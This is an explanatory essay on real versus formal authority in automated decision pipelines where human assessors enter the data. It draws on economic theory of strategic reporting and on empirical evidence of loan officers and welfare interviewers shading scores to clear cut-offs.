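# When people only enter the data: who controls the outcome of an automated decision

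## How a pipeline works when people only enter the data

Automated decision-making uses a computer rule or model to decide individual cases, such as whether a student gets a grant, whether a driver owes a fine, or how much home care an older person receives. In many of these systems, people still do much of the work. They interview the applicant, take a measurement or read a file, and enter what they find. A fixed rule then turns the entries into a decision. Government offices, banks and hospitals have worked this way for decades. The same arrangement arises when people gather facts for an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal.

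The assessor is the person who collects the facts about a case and enters them, such as a nurse, caseworker, loan officer, police officer or rater. An input is any answer, measurement or code that the rule uses. The rule computes a number, called the score, from the inputs. The cut-off is the score at which the decision changes. The rule-setter is whoever chooses the questions, weights and cut-offs, and may be a ministry, a bank, a software vendor or a developer.

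### From deciding to typing

Assessors in such systems often do a job that once carried much more power. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in the Dutch student grants office. Officials there once had enormous leeway. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and they gave girls less than boys on the ground that a girl could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so fixed categories gradually replaced the officials' own descriptions of a case. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. After a new law in 1986, form processors took over from the officials. They typed in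 the students' forms, the computer made and printed the decision, and no official looked at the case unless the student objected.

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever has that right. The grant officials who pressed the buttons in the early 1980s still had formal authority but had lost most of their real authority.

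A clerk with no right to decide anything may still have real authority if the clerk's entries settle the result. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) suggests that the remaining freedom of Dutch officials lay roughly in how they read the information on a form, how they entered it and, at the extreme, in manipulating it to get the outcome they wanted. The paper offers this as a summary of how the work changed and doesn't estimate how often this happened. It covers only large agencies that apply detailed legal rules to huge numbers of similar cases.

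### The stages and who stands at each

| Stage | Who usually stands there | What that person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions, weights and cut-off | The rule-setter and its software designers | Which facts count, how much they count and where the line falls, for every case at once |
| Collecting the facts | The assessor; sometimes the applicant, another agency or a camera | What comes to light about one case |
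| Entering the facts | The assessor or a clerk | The inputs for one case |
| Computing the score | Software | Nothing in the single case |
| Applying the cut-off | Software, or an official who confirms the result | Nothing, unless that official also has an override |
| Override | A supervisor or another authorised official | The result of one case |
| Appeal | An internal reviewer, a tribunal or a court | The result of one case, and now and then the reading of the law behind the rule |
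| Later revision | The rule-setter, often under pressure from courts, auditors or legislators | The rule for all future cases |

Much is already fixed before anyone applies. Laws contain vague terms that someone must define exactly before a computer can use them. Bovens and Zouridis found that in the Dutch agencies, a system designer or a legal specialist working alongside one chose the definitions. The designers of the student grant system based their algorithm for travel expenses on one interpretation of the rules, which an administrative court later rejected. Ministers and senior managers keep the formal authority, since they must approve any new application or link between databases, but Zouridis and colleagues describe software engineers who propose most of the changes and have wide freedom in shaping them.

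Data can be collected without an interview. For Dutch child benefit, the paying agency gets the record of a birth from the municipal register, prepares an application and lets the parents check it. In 2014, a computer made the decision in 77% of cases. Zouridis and colleagues note that agencies mostly reuse each other's data without checking its substance, and rely on citizens to spot mistakes. In effect, the assessor may then be a registry clerk who has no reason to think about child benefit when entering the birth.

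A pipeline may or may not include a person between the score and the result. The Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit run by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), does. Under DWP's *PIP assessment guide part 1*, a health professional considers a list of everyday activities and picks for each a "descriptor", a sentence describing a level of difficulty. Every descriptor has a score. A total of 8 points qualifies the claimant for the standard rate and 12 points for the enhanced rate, but a DWP case manager first reviews whether the evidence supports the chosen descriptors, and then makes the decision. The Dutch system for speeding fines that began in 1990 had no such person. A camera photographed the number plate, administrative police staff entered the data, and the collection agency's computer issued the fine. Before 1990, a driver who could show that a traffic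 sign was missing might have persuaded the public prosecutor to lower the fine, but the new law left no room for this.

An override is the power to replace a result the system has already produced. Some governments insist that people keep this power. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites a Canadian directive that requires a human to make the final decision whenever a federal decision is likely to have a high impact. It also cites Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm helps to screen calls to the child welfare service and supervisors have "full discretion" over the screening decision. Both policies rely heavily on people using this power well, which they may not do.

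A person can alter an outcome by overriding the result or by changing an input. An override leaves the inputs as they were and places a new result over the rule's, so anyone can see that a person stepped in. When someone changes an input instead, the result still comes from the rule and the case looks like any other. A system can permit one and forbid the other. In Australia's home-care assessment, according to My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), an assessor may amend answers if a senior official returns the form, but must not swap one ongoing funding level for another.

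Appeals help only the people who make them. In the Dutch traffic system, no official considered the circumstances of a case until the driver appealed, and Bovens and Zouridis report that few drivers did. Even a successful appeal may not correct the data. In some of the systems that Zouridis and colleagues examined, officials who withdrew a decision could not delete the code that recorded it and could only attach a note that the code was wrong.

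The rule itself tends to be revised late. PIP began in 2013, and DWP published the government's response to the benefit's first full review, *Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment* (2026), in November 2026.

### A small example

Suppose a council offers help at home and uses a form with three questions, on washing, preparing meals and going out. The assessor answers each with a number from 0 (no difficulty) to 4 (cannot do it without help). The weights are 5, 3 and 2, and the council approves anyone who scores 30 or more:

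score = 5 × washing + 3 × meals + 2 × going out

An assessor enters 4, 2 and 1 for an applicant. The score is 20 + 6 + 2 = 28, and the council refuses the application. If the assessor had entered 3 instead of 2 for meals, the score would have been 20 + 9 + 2 = 31, and the council would have approved it. Suppose instead that the assessor keeps the 2 but writes in the comments box that the applicant left a pan on the stove last week and started a small fire. The score is still 28, because the formula has no term for comments.

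The meals answer here is a pivotal input, meaning that changing it alone would move the case across a cut-off. The answer on going out is also pivotal, since a 2 in place of the 1 gives exactly 30. The washing answer has the largest weight but is not pivotal, because it is already at its maximum and lowering it only takes the applicant further from approval. In general, each step up in an answer adds that answer's weight to the score, and the answer is pivotal if the steps available can cover the shortfall (here 30 − 28 = 2). The number of steps needed matters in practice, because an assessor can defend a 3 in place of a 2 much more easily than a 4 in place of a 0.

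So the assessor's power varies from case to case, within limits the rule-setter fixes. If an applicant has a 1 for washing, even 4s for meals and going out bring the score only to 5 + 12 + 8 = 25, which is too low for approval. The rule-setter can change the outcome without changing any answers. If the council raises the weight on meals from 3 to 4, the original applicant scores 30 and gets help, as does everyone else with the same answers.

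An assessor who wants to steer the outcome also has to know which answers could change it, and knowing the weights and the cut-off helps. Some rule-setters keep these secret. DWP does not, and the advice charity Citizens Advice offers the full points table for download. DWP relies instead on assessors obeying an instruction. Its *PIP assessment guide part 2* says that health professionals should not consider the points attached to a descriptor, or whether those points would bring an award.

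### Four ways to the same number

If the meals answer on the council's form is 3, the score is 31 and the result is an approval, at least four different things could have happened.

The assessor may have made an honest error, by meaning to type 2 and hitting the wrong key, or by mishearing the applicant.

Or the 3 may be an honest judgement on a vague question. The applicant can heat soup but has stopped cooking anything else, and two careful assessors could disagree about how much difficulty that is. Real forms contain many such questions. Citizens Advice's *How the DWP makes a decision on PIP claims* explains that a PIP assessor must pick the descriptor that applies on "most days", which the rules define as more than half the days in a year. But the assessor must also consider whether the person can do the activity "to an acceptable standard" and as often as is "reasonably required", and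 both of those phrases remain vague.

Gaming is entering an input one believes to be inaccurate in order to change the result. Here the assessor thinks 2 is the accurate answer, sees that it would mean a refusal, and enters 3. This is gaming even if the motive is kind. An assessor who enters 1 instead of 2 to keep costs down is also gaming.

Finally, complacency means not checking entries or results because one expects the system to be right. The 3 may have been carried over from last year's assessment, when the applicant had a broken wrist, and the assessor clicked past it. A ticked box confirming that the page is correct, such as the one at the foot of each page in the Australian form, is some evidence that somebody checked the page, but far from proof. An unchecked number can still be accurate if the old answer still applies.

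In all four cases the form contains a 3 and the score is 31. The cases differ in what the assessor believed and whether the assessor looked, but the form has no field for either. If a new assessor visits and finds that the applicant cooks quite well, the old 3 was probably wrong, but it could have been a slip, a lie or a leftover value. The right fix depends on the cause, since a second person checking the entries will catch typing slips but won't correct a badly worded question.

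The boundary between judgement and gaming is also blurred. An assessor who is torn between 2 and 3 might pick 3 because it brings an approval. This is not gaming under the definition above, because the assessor doesn't believe that 3 is inaccurate, but the wish for a certain result still decided the answer. DWP's instruction to ignore the points would forbid this too, and any estimate of how common gaming is will depend on whether it counts such cases.

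### Three questions, and the evidence for them

Who controls the outcome in a pipeline like this depends on whether the assessor can change the result, whether anyone checks the inputs and outputs, and who can change the rule or stop a decision before it takes effect. An assessor can have one form of control without another. For example, they may be able to tip a borderline case but have no way to stop a plainly wrong decision if no input they could honestly enter would change it.

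Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Administrative records cover thousands or millions of real cases and can reveal bunching, an unnatural excess of cases just on the favourable side of a cut-off. In the council's files, that would mean far too many scores of 30 and 31 and too few of 28 and 29. Bunching is good evidence that something moved the scores, but usually poor evidence of who did it or why, because a slip and a lie look alike in the file. In an experiment, the researcher can know the true answer and so measure how far people depart from it and what makes them do so more or less, though the stakes are often small and the setting artificial. Fieldworkers who sit beside assessors and talk to them learn methods and reasons that no database contains, but only from a few offices and from people who may not admit to everything. Statutes, court rulings and official guides establish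 who has formal authority and which checks the law requires, but the other three kinds of evidence are needed to find out whether anyone carries out those checks.

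## What theory predicts when one party reports and a fixed rule decides

Economists have long studied what happens when one person knows the facts and another has the right to decide. Most of their models assume the decider can think, like a manager who can doubt a report, ask for more detail or ignore it. A fixed rule can't do any of these things, so the results need some adjusting before they apply to an assessor filling in a form.

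### Control follows information

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) models a superior and a subordinate who choose among several projects that look alike from outside. At least one would do real harm, so neither wants to pick blindly. Each can spend effort on learning what the projects would bring. If the superior learns this, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposed. If she learns nothing, she approves his proposal, as long as their interests overlap enough to make it better than doing nothing.

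Suppose the superior learns the facts in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 90%. She decides for herself in 20% of cases. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9) she approves what he proposes, and in the remaining 8% neither knows the facts and nothing happens. She has formal authority in every case, but he has real authority in nearly three quarters of them. If her workload grows and she learns the facts in only 10% of cases, his share rises to 81% even if he works no harder. Aghion and Tirole expect urgency to have a similar effect, since a superior with little time investigates less before approving. A supervisor who may override a computer's result but has two minutes for each file is in a similar position.

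When a rule replaces the superior, the assessor should have as much real authority as the model allows, because the software doesn't investigate and its only information about the client is what the assessor typed. But the assessor still controls the outcome only in part, because they can only answer set questions, not propose a decision. On the council's form, no other answer could improve the outcome for the applicant with a 1 for washing.

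A human superior also has defences that a rule lacks. She can stop approving proposals if she finds that the subordinate's interests no longer match hers. She can also refuse to approve anything until he provides evidence that his proposal isn't the harmful one. Aghion and Tirole note that this can work even if she has investigated nothing herself, provided she can verify the evidence. A rule-setter can build a similar demand into a form, such as requiring a doctor's letter, but has to think of it in advance and impose it on everyone.

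In this model, closer supervision makes subordinates put less effort into finding things out, because they expect to be overruled. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with models of tax evasion or embezzlement, where everyone knows beforehand which act is wrong and more checking improves behaviour. An assessor's job has elements of both. Entering a false answer is a known wrong, but asking the extra question that brings out last week's kitchen fire takes initiative. Heavier checks might therefore reduce gaming but also lead to less thorough interviews, and we can't tell from the theory alone which effect would be larger.

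### Reports from someone with a stake

How much can a decider learn from a report if the reporter wants a different outcome and lying costs nothing? Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the reporter can convey something, but only coarsely. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired a faulty proof in the paper; the theorem itself was correct.)

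In the textbook version of the model, needs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the decider wants to give each client exactly the help they need, and the reporter wants each client to get 2 points more than that. The reporter can't credibly report exact needs, because the decider knows the reporter would always add a little, but can credibly report broad brackets. In the most informative outcome, the reporter says only whether the need lies in 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64 or 64–100, and the decider gives the midpoint. A reporter whose client is at 16 would like 18 points of help. The two brackets that meet at 16 bring 10 or 26 points, equally far from 18, so the reporter gains nothing by claiming the higher one. If the reporter wants 10 points more instead of 2, only two brackets are possible, below 30 and above it. At 25 points or more, the reports carry no information.

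A yes-or-no decision can be even worse. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course that if the reporter always wants a yes, no report can be informative. A decider who understood this would ignore the form and rely on what she already believed.

The decider in Crawford and Sobel's model can't promise in advance how she will respond to a report. A fixed rule makes that promise, since a score of 30 brings help whatever the rule-setter has come to suspect about assessors. Wolitzky notes that a decider who can commit in this way can achieve more than one who can't, so the commitment isn't a flaw in itself. But it means the rule-setter can discount inflated reports only beforehand, when choosing the weights and cut-off.

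Lying usually has a cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this cost as growing with the size of the lie, and suggests it could come from penalties after an audit, the work of faking figures, or a dislike of lying. Nearly everyone then exaggerates. The decider expects this and marks claims down, so she isn't systematically fooled, but people keep exaggerating because she would mark down a truthful report too. People near the top of the scale run out of higher claims to make, so they make the highest one. Reports reveal more when lying costs more. In Kartik's worked example, at most the lowest 37% of the scale can be told apart exactly when the cost of lying has the same weight as the conflict of interest, and at most 90% when it has ten times the weight.

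Kartik also allows for a decider who sometimes takes claims at face value. A fixed rule always processes claims as if they were true, so the assessor doesn't have to anticipate a sceptical reader. The assessor only has to weigh the gain from an approval against the downside of the lie needed to get it.

### A model with numbers

Suppose an assessor sees a client's true need *t*, on a scale from 0 to 100, and enters a report *r*. The client qualifies if *r* is at least the cut-off *c*. The assessor gains *b* if the client qualifies, perhaps out of kindness or because of a bonus, and pays a cost for any departure from the truth:

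cost = *k* × (*r* − *t*)²

The cost of a lie grows with the square of its size, so a lie twice as large costs four times as much. Let *c* = 60, *b* = 4 and *k* = 0.04.

If a client's need is 55, the assessor gains and loses nothing by reporting it truthfully. By entering 60, the assessor gains 4 from the approval and loses 0.04 × 25 = 1 from lying, a net gain of 3. Entering 65 would bring the same approval but a loss of 4, so the assessor has no reason to go above 60. Entering 60 is still worthwhile when the need is 52, because the loss is 2.56, but when the need is 49 the loss would be 4.84, so the assessor tells the truth.

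The assessor breaks even when the cost equals *b*, which happens at a distance of √(*b*/*k*) = √100 = 10 points. Everyone with a need from 50 to 60 therefore appears in the file as a 60 (assuming the assessor helps at 50, where gain and cost are equal). To cut this distance, the assessor's reach, from 10 points to 5, the agency would have to make lying four times as costly.

Suppose the agency assesses 1,000 clients, ten at each whole-number level of need from 1 to 100, and intends to help the 410 with needs of 60 or more. If every assessor shades reports in this way, 510 people get help, and the file lists 110 clients at exactly 60 and none from 50 to 59.

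A rule-setter who sees this coming can plan for it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied the problem as a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and a "Contestant", who then decides whether to pay for a change to the inputs. The Contestant makes the change only if the cheapest acceptable input costs less than acceptance is worth. Their example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success, until parents start buying books that nobody reads. (Buying the books isn't gaming in the sense used so far, because the number on the form is accurate. Hardt and colleagues use the word more widely.)

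They propose choosing the rule with the response already in mind. For one broad family of costs, which includes the books, they found an efficient method that comes as close as desired to the best achievable accuracy. They proved that no efficient method can do this for costs in general, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. They also tried their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming. Theoretical papers still start from this game, including *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026).

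In the care example, the agency can seemingly correct for the 10-point reach by raising the cut-off to 70. Assessors then lift everyone who scores between 60 and 70 up to the cut-off, but it isn't worth their while to do the same for anyone below 60, so exactly the intended 410 people get help.

But this works only if all assessors shade their reports in the same way. Suppose half of them are strictly honest, and half the clients at each level of need see an honest assessor.

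| True need | Cut-off 60, shading assessor | Cut-off 60, honest assessor | Cut-off 70, shading assessor | Cut-off 70, honest assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 55 | Approved, entered as 60 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 65 | Approved | Approved | Approved, entered as 70 | Refused |
| 75 | Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |

With the cut-off at 60, the agency wrongly approves 50 people who have needs from 50 to 59 and whose assessors shade. With the cut-off at 70, it wrongly refuses 50 people who have needs from 60 to 69 and whose assessors are honest. A cut-off of 65 gives 25 errors of each kind. If 80% of assessors shade, raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 reduces the total number of errors from 80 to 20, but all 20 are refusals of people who needed the help and had honest assessors.

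An honest assessor who sees this happen has a new reason to start shading scores. A truthful reporter in Kartik's model has the same problem, because the decider expects exaggeration and discounts every claim. But Kartik's decider adjusts to each claim, while the council's rule-setter makes one adjustment for all clients and can't tell whose scores needed it.

### What the records should show

If assessors behave like this, scores should bunch at the cut-off, with a gap just below it. The bunching would be less sharp in real files than in the example, because assessors differ in how much they care and how much they mind lying. Bunching at 60 is weak evidence on its own, since people like round numbers. A better test is whether the bunching moves when the rule-setter moves the cut-off.

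Some systems let the assessor see a provisional score and change the answers before submitting. An assessor who doesn't know the cut-off can then find it by trial and error, entering the true answers first and, after a refusal, raising one answer and recalculating. So the logs should show more repeated runs after refusals than after approvals, and the changes should mostly raise the score, whereas corrections of typing errors would move it in both directions.

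Distortion should also grow once assessors know the rule. An assessor who doesn't know the cut-off might think it equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each extra point then raises the chance of approval by one in a hundred, which is worth 0.04 to the assessor. With *k* = 0.04, the assessor does best by adding only half a point to every client's score, so scores don't pile up anywhere. An assessor who knows the cut-off will add as much as 10 points, but only for clients just below it.

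Hardt and colleagues doubt that a secret rule stays secret for long, which weakens what seems a good argument for secrecy. Information leaks, and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who don't know the rule and estimate it from the cases they can observe. Assessors are well placed to do this because they see so many results, so even with a secret rule, experienced assessors would probably shade more accurately than new ones.

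On a form with several questions, the assessor can choose which answers to distort. The easiest way to gain a given number of points is to distort each answer in proportion to its weight divided by the difficulty of lying about it. Suppose the question on meals has a weight of 3 and a difficulty of 4, because anyone can look in the kitchen. The question on going out has a weight of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5, because nobody will follow the applicant to the shops. The ratios are 0.75 and 4, so the assessor distorts the answer on going out more than five times as much, although it counts for less. Most of the distortion should therefore be in the answers that nobody can verify. In bank lending, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that experienced loan officers inflate the parts of a credit rating that a reviewer is least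 likely to correct.

In the model, a lie that nobody can check and a generous reading of a vague question both have a low *k*. The model predicts where answers will drift, but not whether the cause is gaming or judgement.

A second assessor could make an answer verifiable. Wolitzky describes a decider who hears two reports and, if they differ, picks an outcome that both reporters dislike, so neither gains by lying alone. The council could do this by refusing every application on which two assessors disagree. But two assessors who both want approvals might agree on 60 as easily as on the truth, and Wolitzky says the set-up isn't necessarily realistic.

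The theory also predicts no deliberate distortion when the assessor gains nothing from either result (*b* = 0), and very little when the assessor can't tell which answers matter. An assessor who wants refusals, for instance to save money, would produce the opposite pattern, with a cluster of scores at 59 from clients whose true needs are higher. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends Hardt and colleagues' game to people who want different outcomes. An office where some assessors want approvals and others want refusals could have a normal average score and still make many wrong decisions.

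### The rival account: discretion moves to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis, by contrast, describe a change in which the person filling in the form hardly matters any more. They start from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's argument that "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who deal with citizens face to face, in effect make policy through their daily decisions. Computers first turn such an office into a "screen-level bureaucracy", where officials work through fixed templates and digital decision trees. Large agencies may then become "system-level bureaucracies", in which software makes most decisions and the system designers are the key actors. Bovens and Zouridis wrote that in such agencies "the implementation of the law has virtually been perfected".

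They argue that discretion survives but shifts to the people who turn statutes into software. This matters for accountability because many of the older controls they describe, such as a superior's signature, a legal check before a decision goes out or an appeal to a court, deal with one case at a time, while a designer's choice affects every case.

In both accounts, the rule-setter controls the rule. In the numerical example, raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 changes the result for 100 clients, and no assessor can stop it. An assessor can help only their own clients who are within 10 points of the cut-off. Kartik's work also offers a reason to keep the decision at the centre. In his main example, once lying is costly enough, the decider does better by listening to inflated reports than by handing the decision to the person who makes them, however far their interests diverge. This assumes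 that the decider can discount the reports for inflation.

The theories disagree about how much discretion remains in filling in the form. For Bovens and Zouridis, templates and decision trees take discretion out of frontline work. In the strategic models, the assessor keeps as much discretion as the reach allows, however detailed the rule is, and more detail can even increase it. Suppose the single report in the example becomes the sum of four separate answers, each with the same cost of lying. Gaining 10 points through one answer costs 4, while gaining 2.5 points on each of four answers costs 4 × 0.04 × 2.5² = 1. For a total cost of 4, the assessor can now gain 20 points instead of 10, so the reach doubles. This assumes that all four answers are equally easy to stretch, which they may not be, but it shows why a longer form needn't leave the assessor with less power.

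*Loan Origination under Soft- and Hard-Information Lending* (Inderst, 2008) assumes that once a bank relies on credit scoring, the loan officer only enters hard, verifiable facts and so cannot steer the approval. The bank can then pay officers by the number of loans they bring in without making its approval decisions worse. In the care example, this corresponds to a very large *k*. Raising *k* from 0.04 to 4 shrinks the reach from 10 points to 1. Inderst's conclusion follows if the facts are verifiable and somebody would notice a false one. If the officer can easily distort them, paying by volume raises *b* and makes the problem worse.

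Much of the disagreement arises because each side has different kinds of cases in mind. The clerk who typed in a number plate from a speed camera's photograph had no stake in the fine, and anyone could compare the entry with the picture. The clerk could barely affect the outcome, so the designers held nearly all the power. An assessor who spends an hour in someone's kitchen may care a lot about the result and be the only witness to the facts. Zouridis and colleagues accept that some staff can still steer a case through its inputs. They cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded from two Dutch cases that automation hides front-line discretion instead of moving it elsewhere.

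Many agencies have removed the clerk altogether. Zouridis and colleagues describe how Dutch agencies automated the entry of forms during the 1990s and later had citizens fill them in online. This ends the assessor's discretion, but the strategic problem remains because the applicant now enters the data and usually has more to gain from the result than any clerk did. Hardt and colleagues originally modelled this situation.

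It is also hard to settle the dispute by looking at how an agency is organised, because an office can apply its rule perfectly even when its assessors shade many answers. How much control assessors have depends on how many decisions they could change by shading answers. In the example, they could change the decision for 100 of the 1,000 clients, because needs are spread evenly. If most applicants came forward only when they were close to qualifying, that number could easily be 300 or 400.

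## Loan and welfare records: scores that gather at the cut-off

In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications at a bank that used only hard facts. They found that officers with volume-based pay manipulated the ratings, contrary to Inderst's assumption that a loan officer who only enters hard facts can't steer the approval. An earlier version, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), describes in detail how the bank's system worked and what the officers did with it.

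### A bank that kept every attempt

The bank rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The rating combined an outside credit score, personal details such as age, the customer's history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and debts. If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the software rejected the application, and the officer couldn't override the rejection or add a comment. But the officer could change an entry and ask for a new rating as often as they liked.

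Officers earned a fee for every loan that went through, and their bonus, which could reach 25% of salary, didn't depend on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan past the cut-off was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving its rating by one step. But the bank later checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, so a false entry carried some risk.

The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, or "scoring trial", for each application. However, one risk-management system archived all 442,255 trials, and officers generally didn't know this. One file from 4 May 2009 shows five trials in 13 minutes. The customer wanted to borrow €4,000, had debts of €23,000 and earned €1,900 a month, which gave a rating of 12, just missing the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950, which wasn't enough, and then cut the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating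 to 11. These changes are unlikely to be corrections of typing errors, because the officer then tried debts of €19,000, got another 12, and went back to €10,000 before booking the loan.

A single file is weak evidence of how the bank's 5,634 officers behaved, so Berg and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. Applicants whose first entries give an 11 are much like those whose first entries give a 12, except that the software rejects the 12s. If the number of trials rises gradually as ratings get worse but jumps at the cut-off, the rejection is the likely cause of the jump. A policy change in January 2009 allowed a second test. The bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but didn't change the officers' pay scheme or targets.

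| Rating on the first trial | Average trials with the cut-off at 14 | Average trials with the cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

The jump moved with the cut-off, from between 14 and 15 to between 11 and 12. Applicants with a score of 15 were now further from approval, and officers made fewer attempts for them than before. After adjusting for differences between customers, loans and officers, Berg and colleagues estimate that a first rejection led to roughly 30% more attempts.

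This design works only if the first entries were mostly honest. They seem to have been, since first ratings didn't cluster at either cut-off. Officers presumably thought that failed attempts weren't recorded, so they saw no risk in entering the true information first.

About 35,000 applications failed on the first trial, and 16% of those had passed by the last one. That is about 5,600 applications, a little over 2% of the total, including any honest corrections. The other 84% stayed rejected, either because the officer didn't try again or because no change they were willing to make was large enough. The officers could therefore change the result in some borderline cases, while the bank's management could change it for everyone rated 12, 13 or 14 by moving the cut-off.

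### Correction or manipulation?

Extra trials after a rejection could be honest corrections rather than gaming. A surprising refusal might lead an officer to recheck the entries and find a real mistake, whereas nobody rechecks an approval. The bank's default records help to separate the two explanations. If the officer corrected an error, the new rating is more accurate, so a customer who reaches 11 on the fourth trial should repay about as reliably as any other customer with an 11. If the officer made up the figures, the customer's true rating is 12 or worse, and the customer should default more often.

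Loans rated at the cut-off did default more often if the officer had used more than two trials. When the cut-off was 11, 7.8% of loans rated 11 defaulted within a year if the officer had used one or two trials, and 10.1% if the officer had used more. In the earlier period, when the cut-off was 14, the figures for loans rated 14 were 7.1% and 12.1%. An 11 was comfortably good enough in that period, and the gap for loans rated 11 was only about one percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Customers with complicated finances might need more corrections and also be a worse risk, but it would be odd if they were a worse risk only at the rating the bank was using as its cut-off.

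Other details also suggest that officers distorted the data. The first rating helped predict default, but the improvement between the first and last trials did not, although a true correction should have helped too. Loans also did worse when the officer had spent less time on each trial, and when the officer had entered lower debts or costs for the customer. Increases in income or assets had no clear effect. An officer needs documents to add income but can simply leave out a debt, so the distortion was in the entries that are hardest to verify, as the shading model predicts.

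These findings are averages, and we can't identify from the log which of the files with three or more trials are honest corrections, as some must be. The comparison group, files with one or two trials, includes any that an officer gamed successfully on the second trial, so the true gap may be larger. Practised officers may also need fewer trials. Loans from officers who had recently run many trials defaulted more often, and Berg and colleagues suspect that these officers had learned what to enter.

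According to the 2020 article, manipulation was widespread across officers, and low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. Berg and colleagues estimate that the incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

### When a second officer has to approve

An obvious remedy is to have somebody else check the rating. Brown and colleagues could study this remedy because six Swiss banks used the same rating software but had different approval rules. Their data cover 10,568 ratings of 3,661 small businesses by 580 loan officers between 2006 and 2013.

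These officers had more freedom than those at the European bank. The software combined the client's accounts with the officer's answers to seven questions, on topics such as management quality and the industry's outlook, and produced a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The officer could override the rating if they filed a reason. For 77% of ratings, a credit officer then had to approve the proposed rating and could change it. The credit officers' pay didn't depend on how much the bank lent. The loan officers knew beforehand which ratings would need approval, because their rank and the amount at stake determined this.

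Brown and colleagues measured how far an officer had pushed a rating by comparing it with the one the client would have received if the officer had answered "average" to all seven questions and not used the override. Officers pushed ratings up by about 0.2 steps more when a credit officer had to approve them, which is equivalent to proposing a rating one step higher for about one client in five.

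The credit officers undid some of this inflation, lowering the proposals by an average of 0.12 steps, mainly by reversing overrides. They removed about a sixth of the effect of upward overrides but hardly reacted to generous answers on the seven questions. Loan officers seem to have learned this. Those who had completed more than the median of 22 ratings inflated ratings by 0.13 steps through the seven answers, against 0.05 for newer officers, who relied more on overrides. Both groups inflated ratings by about 0.2 steps in total.

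For two of the banks, Brown and colleagues could also see which clients defaulted. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relation to default, so their review apparently added no useful information. The loan officers' upgrades, however, were linked to fewer defaults. Where no approval was needed, 12.5% of financially weak clients defaulted on average, and those upgraded by one step were 4 percentage points less likely to default. The relation was about as strong where a credit officer had to approve the rating. So even when loan officers inflated ratings, they seem to have done it mostly for clients who deserved a better rating.

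This is nearly the reverse of the result at the European bank, where ratings that officers had pushed past the cut-off predicted repayment less well. A likely reason is that the Swiss officers were giving opinions based on knowledge of the businesses that the accounts didn't capture, while the officers at the European bank were deleting debts. A generous entry can make a score more or less accurate, depending on whether the person entering it knows something that the form doesn't ask about.

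The Swiss evidence is weaker, though. The default results rest on 161 defaults. The banks didn't assign approval at random, and most of the variation was between banks, which may have differed in other ways. At the one bank with many ratings of both kinds, the estimated inflation was 0.09 steps and not clearly different from zero after allowing for the officers' experience. We also can't tell from the study how many cruder falsehoods the prospect of a check prevented.

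### A poverty score and a pamphlet

In 1994, Colombian municipalities began sending interviewers door to door for a census of the poor known as SISBEN. The national government supplied the questionnaire and the software, which turned a family's answers on housing, utilities, education, income and household make-up into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that the number of families dropped sharply just above the cut-off.

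In the 2010 version of their paper, which uses the records of about 18 million people, the estimated drop at 47 is never above 0.08 or distinguishable from zero from 1994 to 1997. It jumps to 0.87 in 1998 and peaks at 1.68 in 2001. The government explained the scoring formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet some time after July 1997.

Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for the excess of scores just below 47. They counted all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no break at 47, so the formula itself did not produce the excess. To check whether Colombia's 1999 recession was responsible, they calculated poverty scores from separate household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, and these were also smooth at 47. Municipalities that ran interviews in later years did not have more poor people than those that ran them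 earlier.

It is harder to say who changed the scores. Families could hide their belongings, and there were stories of people borrowing one another's children for the interview. Interviewers, data-entry clerks and local politicians also had opportunities to cheat. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the stored answers, most matched the recorded scores, so in most places nobody had overwritten the result. If anyone cheated there, they did it through the answers that the official software used to calculate the score.

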